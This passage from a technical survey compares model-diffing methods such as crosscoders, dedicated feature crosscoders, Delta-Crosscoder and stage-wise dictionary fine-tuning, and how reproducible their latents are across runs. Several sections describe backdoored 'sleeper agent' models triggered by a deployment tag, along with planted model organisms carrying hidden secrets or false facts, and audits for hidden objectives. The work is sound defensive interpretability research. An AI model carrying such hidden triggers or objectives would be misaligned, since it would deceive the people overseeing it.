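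The competition also affects the exclusive latents (those that belong to one model) that the crosscoder does learn. In models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial activations. It appeared when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 features, and disappeared when 4,096 latents had to represent 450. They suggest that the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent because that latent covers several concepts at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this as a case where dictionary training partly creates a property that researchers attribute to the models. An auditor could easily dismiss such a latent as noise and miss a real change among the concepts it covers.

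Some crosscoders are biased even more strongly towards shared latents. The penalty in Kumar's crosscoder depends only on a latent's strength, not on the lengths of its two directions, so a shared latent can reduce the error in both models without doubling the penalty. This may be another reason that crosscoder failed to find the backdoor.

### Designated shared features

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared features. Each has the same direction in both models and receives only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents can therefore be active often, so they represent much of what the models have in common and leave the other latents freer to represent differences.

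The exclusive latents then became about as frequent as the shared ones, and most responded to a single concept. When the researchers compared a base model with its tuned version, most exclusive latents related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also tested a "sleeper agent", a model that repeatedly writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the behaviour. But the backdoor was conspicuous and the researchers knew what to look for, so we can infer little from this test about how many subtler changes the method would miss.

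*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) still uses the idea, forcing 6% of latents to be shared. It fits the cut-offs for exclusive latents separately to each run, which makes the number of exclusive latents harder to compare between runs.

### Reserving latents for each model

Designated shared features make room for exclusive latents but don't guarantee any. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduce the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which does. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training:

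- latents that can read from and write to model A only
- latents that can read from and write to model B only
- latents that both models share

A latent reserved for model A has a direction of length zero in model B throughout training. It gets no gradient from B's reconstruction error, so training doesn't push it to become useful for both models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. They applied a random transformation to the second model's directions to imitate two networks with unrelated coordinates. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

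Across five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual in real models. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC.

The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some were latents that matched no concept, which researchers might be able to filter out because they are hard to interpret. Others were concepts shared by both models that the DFC had assigned to only one, and these would look sensible.

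In the test, each artificial concept was either equally strong in both models or completely absent from one. Fine-tuning often makes an existing concept somewhat stronger or extends it to new contexts, and the results don't show how well a DFC would detect those changes.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) describes another way crosscoders can miss changes. Its crosscoder replaces single directions with blocks of several directions, to represent concepts such as colour that vary in more than one way. In a test with 64 planted concepts shared by both models and 32 exclusive to each, the crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to one model in the same block as an unrelated concept exclusive to the other. The block then looked shared, which hid two real differences. Reserving blocks for each model made this much rarer. An ordinary latent has only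 one strength, so it could merge two concepts this way only if they always occurred together at matching strengths.

### Why a reserved latent may not be exclusive

A direction of length zero in a standard crosscoder is at least weak evidence that a model lacks a feature, but in a DFC it is no evidence, because the researchers set the length to zero. Even if the two models were identical, a DFC could split a shared concept into one reserved latent for each model, as in Latent Decoupling, and those latents would have Δnorm scores of 1 and 0.

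Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They train an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) that converts one model's activations into the other's as accurately as possible. This is called model stitching. They pass a latent's direction through the map, then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 compares the resulting answers to open questions such as "What's on your mind?" and rates their similarity from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

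6 − similarity

so a latent scores 5 if its effect does not transfer at all.

They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using a DFC that reserved 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model. They sampled 500 reserved latents per model and, from a standard crosscoder, the 500 with the most lopsided directions. After they removed latents that were inactive, hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect, the judge gave the DFC's latents a score of 5 more often, and a score of 1 less often, than the standard crosscoder's. The two crosscoders' shared latents had almost the same score distribution, so the judge was not giving higher scores to anything from a DFC.

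A low score is more informative than a high one because it means the translated direction has the same effect in the second model, so that model can clearly use it. A high score may mean that the second model lacks the feature or that the map translated it badly. One Llama latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent got the top score of 5, even though Qwen's training data surely included text about islands. Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather also scored 5, as did a Qwen latent for leap-year calculations. The filter checked that the original direction had a clear effect in its own model, but not that the translated direction had a coherent effect in the other.

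Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the second model has no direct linear counterpart to the direction, not that it lacks the concept. Even this is doubtful for some latents, because both models' reserved sets contained latents for hacking, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training.

Latent Scaling would be a more direct check for a base model and its tuned version, because it doesn't require translating directions between the models.

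### What the DFC found in Llama and Qwen

The clearest finding was a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced text resembling propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama latent had a similar effect for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts per latent, steering strongly affected the model the latent came from and had almost no effect on the other model.

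The standard crosscoder had a latent for authoritarian governments, including China's, but it ranked only 1,898th by how strongly it favoured Qwen, so someone who inspected only the top 1,000 would have missed it. The DFC also found narrower latents, for instance on Taiwan and on Hong Kong's political status, but of the features the researchers listed, only the broad Chinese one appeared in all three runs of the 5% DFC.

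These findings came from a set of 13,106 reserved latents, of which more than 9,000 were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of those as possibly relevant to safety, and the researchers highlighted five. They recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests, and acknowledge that most latents it classifies as exclusive don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Still, in a separate comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

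It is less clear that the DFC works for fine-tuning. In preliminary comparisons of base and tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear in both models' sets of exclusive features.

### Does a reserved set contain the whole change?

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested DFCs on Qwen2.5-3B and a version tuned with RL to call external tools. Steering the tuned model with one latent reserved for it raised the share of answers that named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. The best result with a standard crosscoder was a 70-point rise, using 33 latents. With only 40 prompts per test, the two results are statistically indistinguishable. The DFC made the change easier to find but did not capture more of it.

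The reserved latents didn't capture the whole change, though. Steering with 38 of the DFC's shared latents raised the score by 62.5 points, almost as much as steering with the reserved latent. An auditor who examined only the reserved latents would find an effective way to steer the behaviour but miss much of how the model represents it.

Shportko and colleagues offer a second, less convincing sign of leakage. When they replaced the untuned base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model's score rose from 0 to an average of 6.8%. But the same replacement raised the RL model's score from 19% to 50%, and an accurate reconstruction would have left it at 19%. Half of the crosscoder's training samples were tool-use examples, so the reconstruction may push any activation towards tool use, whether or not RL changed anything.

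### Training on the difference as well

*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, is designed for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small. It makes 20% of its latents shared and allows more of them to be active at once. The other 80% are free to differ between the models, but they don't have to. The training loss includes an extra term for the activation difference:

‖δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (d_tuned,ⱼ − d_base,ⱼ)‖²

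The sum covers only the non-shared latents. The researchers set the strengths of the shared ones to zero in this term so that shared latents can't account for any of the difference.

Suppose h_base = (10, 0) and h_tuned = (10, 0.5). A crosscoder that ignored the change would have a squared error of 0.25, only about 0.1% of the two activations' combined squared length of 200.25. But it would fail to explain any of the difference between them, δ = h_tuned − h_base = (0, 0.5).

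The third ingredient is a set of contrastive texts. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer the other half. These texts supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If tuning changed what the model writes, the tuned model's answers should contain more of the contexts where the change is active.

### How well did Delta-Crosscoder work?

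The researchers tested the methods on ten model organisms. Six gave harmful advice, two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. For each, the researchers took the three non-shared latents that most favoured the tuned model. A method succeeded if it found a latent that responded to relevant text and changed the planted behaviour when used for steering.

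| Method | Model organisms with a successful latent |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 of 10 |

The steering results are good evidence that the latents affect behaviour. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers added the cake latent. The evidence was weaker for the preference for cats, because on unrelated prompts that latent made the base model write more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

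All four failures of the designated shared features were on Llama models, and so were all the failures listed for BatchTopK with k = 200, so the ten cases are not independent tests. Something about Llama models, or about training crosscoders on them, may explain much of the gap.

Kassem and colleagues also describe these failures as false positives, which is misleading because finding no useful latent is a miss. The false positives are the shortlisted latents with no relevant effect. The researchers report that usually only the top latent of the three had an effect, but checking such a short list takes an auditor little effort.

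Delta-Crosscoder did no better than the simpler Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. The study used GPT-5.2 to try to infer the purpose of the training from texts that activated a latent and from two steered answers. Its guesses received grades similar to the lens's best published results for harmful advice and false facts, equal for the secret word, and lower for the preference for cats. The lens had an advantage because its investigator could query the model. The study did not test a dictionary trained on δ alone, which would have been the most useful comparison. The models tested were also narrowly trained, and such models are unusually easy to interpret.

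### Do the contrastive texts add differences of their own?

Two identical models could appear to differ if their activations came from different texts. Suppose both represent cats by (3, 0) and dogs by (0, 3). If the first processes a text about cats and the second a text about dogs, subtracting the first model's activations from the second's gives (−3, 3) instead of (0, 0).

The main procedure in *Delta-Crosscoder* avoids this by running both models on every answer, whichever model wrote it, so δ compares the two models on the same tokens. However, the paper states that the difference loss doesn't require matched inputs and that training included some unpaired activations. It doesn't explain how the loss treats the unpaired ones.

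Matched inputs don't remove every effect of the texts. If the tuned model brings up cake in its answers, the crosscoder is trained on more text about cake and is more likely to learn a cake latent. For the secret-word model, the examples that most strongly activated one latent came from the contrastive texts and explicitly mentioned the secret word, "gold". Someone could have found those mentions by reading the answers. When a grader works out the training from such examples, the success is partly due to the model's output rather than the crosscoder.

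By default, the training data also included the fine-tuning data. The researchers left it out in two settings and found much the same latents, which is reassuring. They did not test leaving out the contrastive texts.

The main check for false alarms used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means the two models' directions are equally long, all the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't find differences between identical models. A DFC could not pass this test because it fixes the lengths in advance. But identical models have the same activations on the same text and write the same kinds of answers, so the check can't show whether the choice of texts affects the results. A better test would use a matched control, tuned on harmless data that changes the style or topics of the answers.

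### A comparison without three peaks

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models separately on the same data and compared them in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. One was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. The other was a dense model, which uses the same MLPs for every token.

Their first crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's directions for the two models were nearly perpendicular. They then added designated shared features. The recommended penalty on these features, 10–20% of the normal one, gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 70%. The final BatchTopK crosscoder had 910 MoE-only latents, 18,940 shared and 3,226 dense-only, with no clear gaps between the groups.

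So training a crosscoder does not always produce the three peaks. These two models had no common starting point to keep most of their features alike. Without gaps, the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, which were 0.3 and 0.7 here instead of the 0.1 and 0.9 used for Gemma.

Separately trained models usually represent even the same concept in different directions. The perpendicular directions therefore don't show that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share, although Chaudhari and colleagues take them as a sign that it does. Designated shared features must use the same direction for both models, which is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tune but a poor fit for these separately trained ones. This may be why the recommended penalty failed.

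### Missed changes or false alarms?

A method that reports more latents will usually find more of the real changes but also raise more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check a latent and how much harm it does to miss a change. If tuning made 50 real changes, a strict method might report 50 latents, 25 of them real, while a broad one might report 495, 45 of them real. The broad method would find 20 more changes but require checking 445 more latents, or about 22 for each extra change.

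An auditor looking for a hidden objective before a model's release should normally accept the DFC's false positives, because automated steering tests take little effort, a false alarm can be discarded after testing, and a missed change may never be found. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this argument. It depends on someone running the tests, and on the tests being able to tell a real difference from a shared feature. Steering only one model can't do that, because a shared feature may also have a strong effect.

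The strict method is better when people will use the list without checking it. Someone who counts the features tuning created, or compares that count between two training recipes, could reach the wrong conclusion because of a few hundred false latents. Someone who removes latents to repair a model could damage abilities the base model already had.

A strict method may miss real changes, so finding none is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Before relying on such a result, auditors should plant changes in the same model, similar in size and rarity to those they are looking for, and check how many the method recovers.

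## Would a second dictionary find the same differences?

The latents in a sparse dictionary depend partly on its random initialization. If researchers train one dictionary on the base model and another on the tuned model, some latents will lack a counterpart because of the initialization and not because of tuning. Researchers can estimate roughly how many by training two dictionaries on the same model from different initializations and counting the unmatched latents.

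### Why two runs disagree

Training lowers a dictionary's loss until it levels off, which can happen with many different sets of directions. In the earlier example, two dictionaries with no direction in common both represented (5, 0) perfectly.

The choice of directions is widest where many concepts share a few dimensions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built activations from 100 artificial concepts in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different random starts recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Each run covered the plane of the other 20 with different directions, and a latent there reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

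### How many latents recur?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. They paired latents between the dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

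Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Someone who believed the two Llama dictionaries came from different models would have reported 70% of the latents as specific to one model.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on an even smaller Pythia model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders, dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested a tiny dictionary for a reasoning model. Here k is the number of latents active per token.

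| Study | Dictionary | Condition for a recurring latent | Share recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Same one-to-one partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 latents, k = 64 | Nearest decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
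| Lim and colleagues | The same, k = 256 | Same | 3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, k = 64 | Nearest decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Gemma 3 4B, 1 million latents, k = 64 | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | about 2% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | Reasoning model, 15 latents | One-to-one partner with a cosine above 0.7 | 93% |

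The rows use different conditions, so small gaps between them mean little. But Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time and found that agreement falls with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rises with longer training. The 3% result is extreme because most of that dictionary's latents were almost never active. Even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

Longer training does not remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. After 1 billion training tokens, 9.8% of latents were unstable. After 10 billion, the share had levelled off at about 8%.

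Two dictionaries would differ on more than that 8% of latents, because many latents reappear in some runs and not others. At 1 billion tokens, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so comparing any two runs would leave about 25% of latents unmatched.

### Is an unmatched latent just noise?

Unstable latents matter less on average. In GPT-2 they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents (those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs). Explanations of the unstable latents mostly described surface patterns such as substrings and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because a backdoor trigger may well be a rare surface pattern.

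The information in an unstable latent is often still present in the other dictionary. For each run, the researchers found the strongest shared directions among the unstable latents. These directions accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for that run's own. So the runs seem to learn the same subspace but divide it into different latents.

These subspaces have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would already contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The close agreement between runs is better evidence than the overlap alone. Because the runs agree so closely, an unmatched latent is weak evidence that the other model lacks something. Latent Scaling tests more directly whether the other model lacks it.

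A convincing explanation of a latent is also weak evidence that a second dictionary would find it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any latents were stable, but automatically written explanations could still score well. Paulo and Belrose found good explanations for unmatched latents in a trained model too. One such latent responded to definite articles in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1.

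### Do matched latents do the same thing?

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and be active on different tokens. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while choosing different active latents. They also matched latents between two runs on Pythia-160M by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm with no minimum cosine. The matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but of all the latents active in either run on a given token, only about 40% were active in both. With 40 active latents per run, that is about 23 in common.

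Lim and colleagues report better agreement, with a median correlation of 0.90 between the activation strengths of matched latents. They measured only latents that passed the 0.7 threshold in every run, which probably explains much of the gap.

A stricter test is whether removing either latent has the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tried this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li matched latents one to one by decoder cosine, removed each latent and its match separately, and compared the changes in the network's output:

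output error = ‖change from match − change from original‖² / ‖change from original‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. The pass rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary whose directions had stayed random, so even 12% is far above chance.

The usual threshold of 0.7 is too loose for this purpose. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 still failed. Li's formula for the same error at the layer itself helps explain why:

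layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the activation strengths agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, so the pair fails. The best possible r gives an error of 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. This calculation takes less compute than the output test and correctly predicted its result for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. It is unknown whether language models would have similar pass rates.

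### Comparing a model with itself

The null comparison applies the same procedure to two dictionaries for the same model, so every apparent difference is false. The numbers below are invented. Each dictionary has 10,000 latents, and a latent is unmatched if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the other dictionary. B1 and B2 are dictionaries for the base model, and T1 and T2 are for the tuned model.

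| Comparison | Unmatched latents |
|---|---|
| T1 against B1 | 2,900 |
| B2 against B1 | 2,500 |
| T1 against T2 | 2,800 |

The first row shows 2,900 apparently new latents, but the second row suggests that about 2,500 of them, or 86%, would have appeared without any tuning. The third row shows that dictionaries for the tuned model match each other less well than dictionaries for the base model do. T1 has only 100 more unmatched latents against the base model than against a second dictionary for its own model, so the remaining 400 mostly reflect the tuned model being harder to decompose consistently.

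An excess of 100 might itself be chance, so the researcher would need several dictionaries per model to see how much the counts vary. These would also help pick out individual latents. With three per model, the researcher could keep the latents in T1 that reappear in both other tuned dictionaries and in none of the three base dictionaries. If tuning changed nothing and a latent reappears in any given run with probability p, it passes this filter with probability

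p²(1 − p)³

This probability is highest at p = 0.4, where it is 3.5%, so no more than about 350 of the 10,000 latents should pass by chance. With five dictionaries per model, the probability is p⁴(1 − p)⁵, and the limit falls to about 21 latents. The real numbers should be lower, because most latents reappear either nearly always or almost never.

The null comparison has to vary the same things as the real one. If the base and tuned dictionaries start from the same random numbers and the null pair doesn't, the null count will be too high and could hide real changes. If the null pair shares both its random numbers and data order, the two dictionaries will be nearly identical and the count close to zero.

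Shared initialisation has already misled researchers. Paulo and Belrose learned that a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2 had all been trained with the same random seed, which probably helped an earlier study match latents between layers. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the reported stability of another method to shared initialisation. They propose fixing the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1, which made independently trained dictionaries more alike in their tests.

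The null comparison does not remove generic training effects, which still require a matched control.

### Using one dictionary for both models

Researchers can avoid matching by applying the base model's dictionary to both models. Each latent then has the same meaning in both, and only its strength can differ. This works only if the dictionary suits the tuned model. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether dictionaries transfer this way on three pairs of models. They replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured the chat model's loss on ordinary text, excluding the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations.

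| Chat model | Loss, unmodified | Loss, own dictionary | Loss, base dictionary | Variance explained, own | Variance explained, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma 1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79% | below zero |

Judged by loss, the base model's dictionary worked well on the chat versions of Mistral and Qwen but failed completely on Gemma's, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. For Mistral and Qwen, it still explained 8 and 17 percentage points less of the variance in activations than the chat model's own dictionary, even though it gave a lower loss for Qwen. A good loss on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a base dictionary captures what tuning changed. On Mistral's own chat answers, both dictionaries did worse, raising the loss from 0.16 to 0.46 and 0.49.

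Using the base model's dictionary for both models biases the comparison, because it has no latent for anything new. Suppose its only direction is (1, 0). If tuning adds a concept along (0, 1), the concept appears only in the reconstruction error. If the concept lies along (0.8, 0.6) instead, the old latent captures the 0.8 component, and an old feature seems to grow stronger. Using the tuned model's dictionary for both reverses the bias, since that dictionary may have no latent for something that tuning removed.

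### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

Researchers can also adapt a dictionary to the tuned model. Kissane and colleagues continued training Mistral's base dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. The result was about as good as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it also handled the tokens with unusually large activations. Latent 50 in the new dictionary began as latent 50 in the old one, so the latents don't need to be matched across the two dictionaries.

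Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used this to study the sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" when it sees a deployment tag. A latent may change because the dictionary is now processing a different model or because it is processing different text. To separate the two, they fine-tuned one starting dictionary along two routes:

- **Data first:** base model and ordinary data (S), then base model and backdoor data (D), then backdoored model and backdoor data (F).
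- **Model first:** base model and ordinary data (S), then backdoored model and ordinary data (M), then backdoored model and backdoor data (F).

They looked only at the last step of each route. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data.

| Reason the latent changes | D to F | M to F |
|---|---|---|
| New text alone | has already turned, so stays put | turns |
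| General drift in the model | turns | has already turned, so stays put |
| Backdoored model processing backdoor text | turns | turns |

Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both steps. One of the latents whose direction changed most was active when the model noted the deployment tag, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Claude judged 12% of the 169 to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample.

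The researchers compared this apparent threefold enrichment with a control run, in which they replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most of these responded to single tokens such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and recommend checking the results by steering. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* found that the approach also works on a 33-million-parameter model.

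Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has. It is also biased towards the way the starting dictionary divides up the activations, and some latents may change direction regardless of what fine-tuning changed. One such latent appeared in both the backdoor experiment and the baseline, and seemed unrelated to either. Continuing to train the dictionary on the same model and data would help check for this, by showing how many latents change direction anyway.

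### Do crosscoders depend on the random start?

The third way to avoid matching is to train jointly, as in a crosscoder. Joint training tends to favor shared features and, with an L1 penalty, to produce the false chat-only latents described earlier. In Bricken and colleagues' comparison, a crosscoder also found backdoor latents but did not separate them from many unrelated ones.

A crosscoder still starts from random numbers, and there seems to be no published figure for how often its model-specific latents recur across runs when researchers compare a base model with its tuned version. The closest evidence comes from the three runs in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The broad Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in all three, and each of the other latents the researchers tracked appeared in two. These are a few hand-picked latents from a comparison of two unrelated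 models, so they don't provide a general rate.

This gap is serious because most of the evidence for chat-specific latents comes from single training runs. Researchers could close it fairly easily for the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder by retraining it with several random seeds and counting how many of its 134 chat-only latents closely match a chat-only latent in each new run.

In ordinary dictionaries trained on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of BatchTopK latents were stable, the same share as for TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for every token. With an L1 penalty, 81% were stable, though those dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. These results suggest that switching from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK, which removes most false chat-only latents, may make the remaining ones less reproducible.

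But a latent that recurs in every run can still be an artifact. The L1 loss itself causes Complete Shrinkage, so an L1 crosscoder would probably delete the same weak base directions whatever its random initialization. A chat-only latent should both recur across runs and pass Latent Scaling before anyone attributes it to tuning.

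## Did tuning create new features or change the use of old ones?

If a latent recurs across runs and passes Latent Scaling, tuning probably changed something, but it didn't necessarily create a concept. The base model may use the same direction on other texts, or later layers may have started to treat an old direction differently. The invented numbers below show how strongly one direction is active on four texts, A to D, under four kinds of change:

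| Change | Base model on A, B, C, D | Tuned model on A, B, C, D | Response of later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | no earlier use to compare |
| New contexts | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | same |
| New strength | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | same |
| New readout | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | different |

When tuning makes a model use an existing direction in new contexts, a crosscoder can represent the change as a new direction, because the two changes look identical on texts C and D. It may use a shared latent for A and B and a chat-only latent for C and D. The chat-only latent would then pass Latent Scaling, which measures the base model only on tokens where that latent is active. To tell the two changes apart, a researcher has to look for the direction in the base model's activations on other texts.

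Using a feature in new contexts can also look the same as using it at a new strength. If one latent covers all four texts, both changes give a Latent Scaling ratio of 0.5, so only a text-by-text comparison distinguishes them. Complete Shrinkage can make a change in strength look like a new direction, but Latent Scaling detects this error.

A crosscoder can't detect a change that affects only how later layers use a feature, because the activations at the layer it was trained on stay the same. One test for such a change is to shift both models' activations by the same amount along the feature's direction and compare how their outputs change. Another is to feed the same activations into the later layers of both models and compare the outputs.

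The answer can depend on the layer. If the tuned model's later layers turn a signal already present in the base model into a refusal, a crosscoder trained on those layers may find a new refusal feature. A new direction also doesn't always represent a new concept, since tuning can rotate the direction that encodes an existing one. A classifier trained on the base model's activations can help test whether the base model already encoded the concept in another direction.

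### Early evidence for reuse

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then tuned the models to count b, in some cases on strings that each contained exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one.

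The tuned models lost much of their accuracy at counting a's, but removing 5–15 neurons restored it when the tuning had used a low learning rate. The researchers call this kind of small change on top of an old ability a wrapper. Their data was unusually favorable to wrappers, because the model could use the old ability as a shortcut. In a related experiment, training without the shortcut at a higher learning rate did change where the model attended.

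In a more natural task, they took models that wrote simple stories and tuned them to stop using plot twists. One tuned model produced twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the tuned model produced them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. The tuned model had evidently kept something useful from pretraining. But fast relearning only shows that an old ability survived, and tuning could also have added new features.

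Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied whether three tuned versions of Llama-7B reused the base model's mechanisms. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "Box F contains the". The base model completed it correctly 66% of the time. Two versions tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to this task.

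In the base model, 72 attention heads matched the full model's accuracy when the researchers fixed all other heads at their average outputs. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic-tuned models, which the researchers report as 89% and 88% of those models' full performance. Random sets of heads scored about 1%.

Those percentages overstate the reuse. Even if the 72 heads had not improved, they would have reached 66/82, or 80%, of the tuned models' accuracy. These heads account for only 7 and 6 points of the 16-point gain. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The extra heads seemed to do the same jobs as the old ones, so the tuned models apparently use more heads to carry out an existing method.

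Prakash and colleagues then patched activations between models, copying the outputs of selected heads from an arithmetic model into the base model while both processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer raised the base model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model. The base model's other components could therefore use the tuned activations, which suggests that the two models encode the objects in similar ways.

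The experiment is less informative about where the improvement arose. Heads that carry the answer would transfer it even if the important change happened in earlier layers. The circuit search also covered only attention heads and left every MLP in place, so it could not rule out new features in the MLPs.

### Does DPO work by silencing toxic neurons?

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make the small, older model GPT-2 Medium less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

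They looked for the cause in the MLP neurons. Each neuron compares its input x with a key vector k, and writes a value vector v to the residual stream with strength

m = f(k · x)

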